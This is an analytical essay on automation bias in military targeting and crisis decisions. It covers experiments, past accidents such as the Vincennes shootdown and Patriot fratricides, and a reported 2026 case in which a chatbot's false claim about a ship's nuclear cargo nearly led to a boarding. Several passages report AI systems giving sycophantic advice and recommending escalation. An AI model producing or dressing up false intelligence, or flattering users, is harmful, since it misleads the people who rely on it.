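A 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which the cadet study quotes, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. Occasional failures remind users to check a tool's advice, but after months of correct advice they learn that checking is usually a waste of time.

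This can cancel out an improvement in the software, as an invented example shows. A station's old software gets 100 of every 1,000 labels wrong. The duty officers know it is poor, so they check 950 of the labels and catch every error among those, and about five wrong labels reach headquarters. New software gets 10 in 1,000 wrong. The officers come to trust it and check only 200, which saves them work but lets about eight wrong labels reach headquarters.

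The result depends on how much less the officers check. If they still checked half the labels, five errors would get through, the same as before, and if they checked more than half, fewer would. So the better software may well be worth buying, but the air force can't predict from the software's error rate alone how many false labels will reach headquarters.

People's trust in a tool depends on how accurate they believe it is, which may differ from how accurate it actually is. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. They also cite the British Post Office's reliance on a faulty accounting system. The authorities wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches, even though trusting the system meant believing that hundreds of them had turned to theft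 and fraud. Headquarters staff who have had a good year with one version of a tool could easily place the same trust in the next version.

### Stress, workload and time limits

Time limits, difficult tasks, heavy workloads and stress can each make automation bias worse, but according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita they can also reduce it. A person short of time and attention may not check the machine's output, while a frightened person may hold on to a first impression and ignore the output. Which happens plausibly depends on whether the output fits what people already fear. During a dispute over an island, officers may readily accept the label "military" and doubt the label "civilian". Wrongly accepting the first and wrongly doubting the second would both make escalation more likely. This is conjecture, but it would explain why the research findings are mixed.

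Workload can also force people to rely on a machine even when they judge its reliability correctly. If the duty officer needs three minutes to check a label by phoning the civilian controllers, there is plenty of time to check ten labels an hour. Checking thirty would take 90 minutes, so the officer has to take at least ten of them on trust, however sceptical they are. The Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour leaves even less time for each check. Teaching officers about automation bias would do little to help because they would still lack the time to check.

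SIPRI also warns that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. If the software shows the reasons for a recommendation, a commander with eight minutes to decide can at least test one of them, but otherwise can only accept or reject the recommendation.

An organisation can also write over-reliance into its rules. If a standing procedure tells staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues trace the cause to the senior officers who approved it, not to the operator. Tuesday's fighter launch is an example.

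### An experiment with aircraft pictures

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice on a simple military task. In 2022 they surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

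The participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They then judged ten test pictures. In the first five, the features were partly obscured and participants had 10 seconds per picture. In the last five, one feature was not visible at all and they had 7 seconds per picture.

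In about eight of every nine rounds, participants received advice after answering and could then change their answer. In the other rounds, their first answer was final. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was deliberately wrong about half the time.

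People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst than from a well-tested algorithm, but the reverse was true when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may regard even an unfinished algorithm as safer than an inexperienced analyst. People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Participants who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

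Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI with an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. After receiving AI advice, people with the least background changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

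The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. People at the peak were easier to persuade, which is a fault only if the advice was bad. The low rate at the far end is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the scores were below about 0.31 on an index that reached 0.86. Participants who did poorly during practice provide better support for the theory. As their AI background increased, the share of their changes that went from wrong to right, rather than from right to wrong, rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

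People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This is the experiment's only result on pressure, and it can't be attributed to time pressure alone, because those rounds also had a worse picture and always came last, when participants may have been tired or bored.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny bonus in course marks, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

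| | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer, all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, only easier rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last two rows measure automation bias directly. They exclude the harder rounds, where a missing feature made the advice impossible to verify. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and could not mislead anyone, so the 8.3% and 18.2% are more useful. These two figures are also adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in it. The cadets' estimate is based on only 20 errors, but its 95% confidence interval (4.4% to 12.1%)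 does not overlap with the public's (15.0% to 21.3%).

The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. The public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. These rates come from a separate breakdown whose overall figures are about half those in the table. The paper does not explain the difference, but the cadets changed their answers less often than the public in both sets of figures.

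The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds with AI advice and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that both groups were more prone to aversion than to automation bias. For the cadets, 44.4% is 229 of 516 rounds. But the advice was correct in only about 258 of those rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. If so, the figure is a poor measure of distrust, and the difference in aversion between the two groups may be larger than reported.

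### Less biased, or just better at the task?

Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training, which includes the use of AI, may have made the cadets better judges of machine advice, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Some of the difference may simply reflect the cadets' greater skill at the task. In practice, they got 77% of answers right, while the public got 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by adopting the answer of an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively, so they may end up with a wrong answer without having trusted the machine unreasonably. The cadets had better reason to keep their first answer.

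The gap between the groups remains after the statistical adjustment for practice scores, which is meant to remove this effect. But the adjustment probably removes only part of the difference in skill, because five pictures are too few to measure skill well. About 19% of people who guessed every time would get at least four right by luck.

It also gives little evidence that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. Once the analysis separated West Point from the public, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may explain the result, such as their general military training, how the academy selects students, or how attentive they were. For example, members of the public who clicked carelessly through an online survey would both score poorly in practice and change their minds carelessly.

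The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. The first point is persuasive, but the second is less so because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and many people have since seen a chatbot give a fluent but wrong answer. A new public sample in 2025 might have been warier too.

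Horowitz and Kahn defended using ordinary adults in the larger survey partly by arguing that they should perform this task much as military personnel would. But cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as similar civilians. Whatever the cause of this difference, the public's error rates are a poor guide to how often soldiers would make the same errors.

Both results apply better to the duty officer at the radar station than to the commander. Like the duty officer, the participants had to put an aircraft quickly into one of two categories. The commander's job is very different, because a commander has minutes or hours, can telephone people, sees several reports that may share a source, and knows that a mistake could kill. The participants worked alone, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. They also had no long experience of the tool, so the experiment could not detect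 the complacency that builds up when a tool performs well for months. It also could not measure errors of omission, because the adviser never stayed silent about a threat that the participant could still have acted on.

### When the decision is whether to strike

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to testing a real decision about force in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which they built a replica of an AI decision support system used in military targeting. Their summary, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, most of all when many civilians might be harmed.

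*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) argues that this finding should not be surprising. Wider research on AI and decision-making suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, although legal and ethical writers often assume that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system recommends. Shereshevsky also warns that the finding comes from a single study with clear limitations.

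The study is good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to software, but weaker evidence of how well they spot its mistakes. An officer might approve fewer AI recommendations overall and still approve the wrong ones. A preference for human sources counts as aversion in the strict sense only if the software was at least as reliable as those sources.

When Kahn and colleagues gave participants more detailed information, the gap between human and AI sources disappeared. The researchers see this as a sign of more thoughtful evaluation. But greater willingness to approve AI-recommended strikes is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound, and other research they cite finds that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

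The Israeli and American results are compatible because the tasks differed. People classified the pictures of aircraft quickly and without consequences, while in the replica they were asked to approve an attack. A crisis involves both kinds of decision, usually made by different people. The analyst who accepts a label may not think much is at stake, and the commander who would hesitate over an AI recommendation to fire may never learn that the "military aircraft" in the report began as a software label. High stakes would then make people careful at the end of the chain, when they could no longer see where the error came from.

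### Advice in the form of an argument

Unlike a system that only labels aircraft, a language model can give reasons for a course of action, and its user can argue back. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants AI advice in 30 decisions from economics and the social sciences. The advice was measurably sycophantic. It flattered people and gave more reasons for what they already leaned towards. On average, it still moved their choices away from their initial leanings, although most of the experts the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected it to make those choices more extreme.

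These were not military decisions, so the result may not apply in a headquarters. If it did, consulting a model might make an aggressive commander more cautious and a cautious one more willing to use force. The effect on a crisis would then depend on who was in command and on what the model tended to recommend.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* states that automation bias can make misjudgement, and even inadvertent escalation, more likely. This is plausible, but neither the aircraft-picture experiment nor the Israeli replication tested it, because no adversary responded to the participants' choices. CSIS researchers came closer to testing it by showing military officers advice from an AI. According to a second-hand account, officers who saw escalatory advice made more escalatory choices. The account omits the number of officers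 and the size of the effect, so it deserves little weight for now.

Officers could well receive escalatory advice from AI tools. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* tested eight language models on foreign policy scenarios. All eight recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia, and some models were more inclined to escalate than others. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict*, which describes the institute's wider research, recommends that models be tested before anyone uses them as advisers, for failures such as recommending force prematurely, misreading an adversary's intent and becoming unstable under time pressure.

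An officer who escalates after reading escalatory advice from a machine may be showing automation bias, but the advice may also have been sound. An experiment to test for the bias would have to give some officers bad advice and check whether they noticed. It would also have to give others the same words from a human staff officer, because people may follow escalatory advice from a colleague just as readily as from a machine.

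## What do earlier military accidents and false alarms show?

Real accidents are harder to interpret than experiments, where the researchers know the right answer. But accidents show how people treat machines when they fear for their lives, which experiments without real danger can't show, and sometimes a recording survives of what was on the screens.

### Seven minutes on the USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, shows them to the crew and guides missiles towards them. Aegis also records its own data, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared with the crew's testimony for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

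The *Vincennes* was firing at Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas. Airlines shared the airport with the Iranian military, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence had also warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. The year before, an Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS *Stark*. After that, American commanders received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

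| Minutes after take-off | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 km away, civilian code | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 | 63 km, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | An F-14 |
| 4 | 54 km, 7,000 feet | A closing F-14 (one officer: possibly an airliner) |
| 5 | 37 km, about 10,000 feet | An F-14 that ignored warnings |
| 6 | 28 km, about 11,000 feet | Losing height and gaining speed |
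| 7 | 19 km, 12,950 feet, still climbing | Descending towards the ship |

The mistaken F-14 identification came from a transponder code. Transponders on aircraft answer a radio query with a number. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. In the third minute, a sailor saw a Mode II code on a small indicator, separate from the main Aegis display, and announced an F-14 because intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. The code was probably genuine but came from another plane. When an operator selected an aircraft, the indicator picked up replies from the aircraft's position at that moment, and this listening zone did not move with the aircraft. The sailor left the zone on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from a military plane parked there. The code never appeared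 again, but a crew member had already tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen.

The mistaken belief that the plane was diving came from spoken reports. In the last minute before the launch, a petty officer who coordinated the air picture kept announcing that the plane was losing height, and ended up yelling. The captain's adviser on air warfare passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him, which showed the altitude rising. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators. The large screens that the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time.

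Nobody has settled why the petty officer reported a dive. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have called out the decreasing distance to the airliner and that listeners took it for altitude. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) describes a technical explanation by Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number ended up on a distant American jet that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read the wrong plane's altitude. The official timeline gives this some support. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft about 200 km away, flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots that the crew later reported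 for the airliner. But that aircraft was at 11,900 feet, while the crew reported the airliner at 7,800.

The ship's captain, Will Rogers, objected to the psychological explanation, arguing that five people at five consoles could hardly have imagined the same dive. But they shared a voice circuit with the man who was yelling. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether the others had reached their view independently, so their agreement may not have confirmed the dive.

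### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Aegis had the right altitude, speed and civilian code for the aircraft, but the crew had to work out from these clues what it was. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not even tell a large plane from a small one. The civilian code proved little, because Iranian military aircraft had used such codes and had sometimes followed airline routes. The Department of Defense investigation therefore only partly supports the common summary of the disaster, that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to take it in. Kahn and colleagues put it roughly this way in their CSET study of automation bias.

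The record also counts against the idea that the crew was biased against the machine. They put too much trust in one electronic reading, the Mode II code, and after that they trusted each other. The adviser on air warfare never looked at the altitude on his readout, so he did not reject it.

It is unclear whether better information would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that either the dive report or the mistaken F-14 tag decided the matter. He reasoned that without the tag the plane would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the default label that an operator gave the plane as it crossed the coast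 did more harm than the two errors that followed.

The response of another American ship shows that it was possible to judge the plane correctly. The frigate USS *Sides*, about 33 km from the *Vincennes*, tracked the same plane, and its captain judged it harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and emitted no fighter radar signals. Two of his sailors recalled recognising it as a regular pilgrim flight and telling an officer, who did not remember being told. The *Sides* was in an easier position, however, because it was not in a gun battle and the plane was not coming straight at it.

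Several checks could have stopped the missiles. Rogers had meant to fire when the plane was 37 km away, but he held off until it was at about half that distance. He also asked the admiral in charge for agreement. The admiral had no live data from the ship and relied on the *Vincennes*'s report that the plane was an F-14. He agreed on condition that the ship warn the plane first. A sailor looked for the plane in the flight schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the time zones differed, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The warnings went out on distress frequencies that the pilot was probably too busy to monitor. Even if he was listening, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, only one warning, sent by the *Sides* 40 seconds before the launch, was clear enough that he could not have thought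 it was for someone else.

A close-range defensive gun and one console were out of order that day, but Fogarty found that no fault in Aegis had contributed to the disaster. Aegis gave the correct altitude, and people misreported it. The Mode II code is harder to classify. The indicator worked as designed, but a display that can put one plane's code beside another plane's symbol makes this mistake easy to make. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the listening zone follow the selected aircraft.

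More than nine hours after shooting down the airliner, the *Vincennes* was still reporting that the plane had been a descending F-14. Crowe at first told the public that the plane had been diving at over 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists how Fogarty contradicted him on each point. Early reports also placed the ship in international waters, when it was in Iranian waters. If Iran had retaliated that day, Washington would have been deciding what to do next with less accurate information than the ship's own tapes contained.

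### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

On 23 March the software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. This mistake was close to an expected error. The rules allowed a battery to defend itself against such missiles, and the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. The jet's transponder should have shown that it was friendly, but this identification system "performed very poorly" in the war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Exercises had already exposed the weakness, and the panel was puzzled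 that nobody had fixed it. British investigators suspected that the Tornado's transponder had also failed.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and destroyed it with a missile, but no one was hurt.

The third incident resulted from a safeguard. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the system, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby. Interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor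 used its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

This is nearly a textbook example of a normal accident. Each measure made sense alone, but the officer either did not know or did not remember their combined effect. It is less clear whether anyone should have expected the false track. In *Machine Failing*, Ding considers it relatively unpredictable, while Hawley recalls that operational tests after the 1991 Gulf War had already produced some of the same kinds of incident.

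Patriot's friendly-fire record looks awful when measured per engagement but excellent when measured per coalition sortie. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate at 18% of engagements, or two out of 11. Ding also counts the F-16 incident and gets three out of 12, or 25%. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 times, and Patriot shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The rate per engagement is high because the batteries had only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles to engage. As with other alarms for rare events, a few errors made up a large share of the total, and here they caused casualties.

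Patriot crews were not prepared for a sky with far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. The Defense Science Board adds that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Army did so because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to work through each step. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, at least eight of them successfully. But habits that suit a heavy missile attack are dangerous when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

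After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley doubts this would have worked against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The rule was never tested against them because no more came.

### The Army's habits and the Navy's

Kahn and colleagues compare the organisations behind Aegis and Patriot because the two systems have similar capabilities, including firing without human input. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said that training relied on rote drills. In the Navy, several sailors work on identifying an aircraft. They can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode, and the training material warns that the identification equipment can fail. Both services had disasters, although on this account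 the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on people.

The difference in habits seems real, but two cases 15 years apart can't show how much it mattered. The Navy manual that the study quotes dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. The manual also includes a rule that if time is short and the right identification signal does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This hardly fits the picture of careful human judgement, because a sailor who applies the rule adds very little that software couldn't.

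In practice, the two approaches can also be hard to tell apart. In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### Routine work in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, while the United States was pressing the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, some of the most alarming moments came from routine work that nobody had thought to stop. The political scientist Scott Sagan reconstructed them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which applied normal accident theory to nuclear weapons.

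During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California put nuclear warheads on missiles normally used for tests. Early on 26 October, the base went ahead with a test scheduled before the crisis and launched an unarmed Atlas missile over the Pacific. The rocket worked and the crew followed its instructions. But if Soviet intelligence had known about the warheads and then detected the launch, it would have had trouble telling the test from an attack. As far as anyone knows, Moscow did not connect the launch with the warheads.

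On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane flew from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect air samples, a routine way to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard for the pilot, Charles Maultsby, to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and the American fighters sent to protect him were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. Maultsby got home, almost out of fuel. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy the next day that such a plane could easily be taken for a nuclear bomber.

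The next morning a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Its operators were running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Other radars that should have been able to check the report were not operating, and the unit that normally told the station about passing satellites had other work because of the crisis. Officers learned that the alarm was false when the predicted time of impact passed and nothing exploded near Tampa. The radar had detected a real object and the tape had played correctly, but the operators misread the output.

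The alert measures meant to make the country safer made each of these incidents more dangerous. They put warheads beside a test range and nuclear missiles on fighters, and they removed the people who would have recognised a satellite. Alert measures also added to the danger in a case that did involve a fault. On 25 October a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, bad wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed the order because their commanders had told them there would be no drills during the alert. Someone had to drive out to the runway to stop them.

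It is fair to call Duluth a success, because someone caught the error in time and no weapon went off. Vandenberg was different because nobody intervened, and the outcome depended on what the Soviet side happened not to notice.

### Two alarms that people stopped

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD (the joint American and Canadian air-defence command), the Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber force showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Test data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. *Machine Failing* also mentions a momentary circuit failure at a ground station at the same time. The screens correctly displayed what the computers received, so the main fault lay in how the organisation handled its test data.

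Procedure called for preparations before anyone was sure the warning was real. Missile crews went on alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Within minutes, officers had contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that they had detected nothing. This check was very useful because the stations' data had not passed through the computer that contained the exercise. The following June, a faulty chip caused more false alarms. This time the equipment itself had malfunctioned, and one clue was that screens in different headquarters did not match.

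The Soviet Union also had a false alarm on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after it shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, was supposed to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he told his superiors that this one was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars later detected no missiles.

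The usual explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. If so, the false alarm was neither a malfunction nor an expected error. The evidence doesn't show that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. Much of that story comes from interviews he gave years later, and he had no authority to launch anything. His superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation too.

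These alarms ended better than the one on the *Vincennes* partly because NORAD had an independent source to call and because both nuclear alarms looked wrong. In 1979 no crisis would have explained a sudden attack, and in 1983 an attack with only five missiles made no military sense. The crew of the *Vincennes*, however, had been told to expect a single fighter coming out of Bandar Abbas during a gun battle. Time alone does not explain the difference, since the officers at NORAD needed only a few minutes and Rogers had almost four between first hearing of the plane and deciding to fire.

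### The cases nobody hears about

Accidents that kill people usually become public, but near misses do so only if someone talks or an archive opens. That has happened far more often in the United States than in Russia or China. The Soviet false alarm that Stanislav Petrov handled in 1983, for example, stayed secret until the 1990s. The known cases therefore probably understate how many near misses there have been.

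Famous false alarms can also make warning systems look worse than they are, because alarms that crews quickly dismiss get little attention. A US Senate inquiry in 1980 counted 147 alarms in 18 months that officers had to assess as possible attacks, and only a handful became famous. The nuclear cases can offer only limited reassurance, however. Historians can only study false alarms that did not end in nuclear war, so every case will seem to show that somebody stops the escalation in time.

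Most of these incidents show little about how an adversary responds. The Patriot batteries hit allies, who had no reason to strike back. In most of the other cases, the adversary did not know what was happening until it was over. The U-2 flight is the main exception, since both countries sent up fighters within hours.

The *Vincennes* case is the strongest evidence against the view that such accidents easily lead to wider wars. The American warship shot down a scheduled flight during a battle with Iranian forces, killing 290 people, and Iran did not escalate. Two weeks later, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. But it was losing that war after eight years of fighting, and a less exhausted government might have responded differently.

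## What have recent wars shown about AI-assisted mistakes?

The crews in the older cases misread labels and numbers on a screen. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American commanders nearly sent an armed party onto a Chinese ship because of a written intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their article relies on unnamed sources, and most other coverage repeats it, so the many news stories provide little more evidence than the CNN article alone.

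### From a manifest to a boarding party

The incident began with intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. According to Ynetnews, which retells CNN's account in detail, this intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases, and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

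The report caused immediate alarm, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. The ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive.

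| Step | Person | Procedure | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | An analyst asks a chatbot about the manifest | No common standard for verifying AI output | None |
| Answer | None | None | Combines open and secret sources and misidentifies the cargo |
| Report | The analyst passes on the answer | A standard format that readers trust | Puts the finding into that format |
| Decision | Commanders take the report for ordinary intelligence | Not public | None |
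| Preparation | A boarding party gets ready and aircraft take off | Not public | None |
| Check | Officials re-examine the report and stop the operation | Unknown whether a rule required this | None |

Nobody has explained how the chatbot reached its conclusion, but a hypothetical example shows one way it could have happened. Suppose a ship's manifest lists vacuum pumps, which are used in both food factories and uranium enrichment plants. A public article links such pumps to enrichment, and an intercepted call mentions the ship and an Iranian buyer. All three sources are accurate. A language model asked about the cargo may answer that the ship is carrying pumps for enrichment, because that answer fits all three. The analyst would then have a claim that seems to be supported by three sources, although none of them contains it.

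The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer in a chat window knows it came from a chatbot. In the standard format, the same answer looked like any other intelligence report, which commanders are used to relying on. Readers could no longer see where the claim came from, much as happened with the word "military" in the analyst's summary on the strait.

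Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, though nobody has reported how much the analyst checked. It fits the commanders less well, because they apparently did not know that a machine was involved, so they were relying too much on a colleague's report. Training them to be sceptical of chatbots would not have helped unless they could see from the report that a chatbot had produced the claim.

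Human analysts also make this kind of mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

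### What remains unknown

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. There are several candidates. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* mentions a reported deal that lets the military use Grok, as well as partnerships with NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon. A public chatbot would not normally have access to secret databases, so the analyst probably used a government system or pasted secret material into a commercial one, which would be a security problem. The two may not differ much in accuracy. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

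It is also unclear which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. TechRadar points out that it is not public whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation. No one has disclosed the rank of the officers who approved the preparations.

The boarding may have been minutes or hours away. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four sources for the move to intercept the ship but only two for armed personnel preparing to board it, while Ynetnews cites four for both. TechRadar's headline calls the components of a weapons programme "nuclear arms", and Engadget writes that the military nearly attacked the ship. The story became less exact as journalists passed it on, roughly as the intelligence about the manifest had.

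The most important unknown is why officials looked at the report again. If a rule requires someone to recheck the underlying intelligence before any boarding, a planned safeguard worked, although very late. If one officer happened to find the claim odd, the next false report may not be caught. In either case, the officials had more time than the crew of the *Vincennes*, because a cargo ship takes days to reach port. But the analyst and the report's first readers presumably had some of that time too, and as far as anyone knows, they did not use it to check the claim.

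### A malfunction, or an error the organisation let through?

The chatbot's error seems to have been predictable. One source told CNN that it was not an isolated case, so parts of the military had probably seen the problem before. Officials also told CNN that there is no single set of rules for how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations.

The intelligence agencies were still working out such rules that summer. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said analysts were experimenting with how to validate and cite AI-assisted findings. The article lists practical challenges, including how much confidence to place in a machine-generated insight and what standards to apply when AI-generated content goes into finished intelligence. If Special Operations Command had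 not answered these questions either, it would be unfair to put most of the blame on one analyst, though the analyst would deserve more of it for breaking a clear rule.

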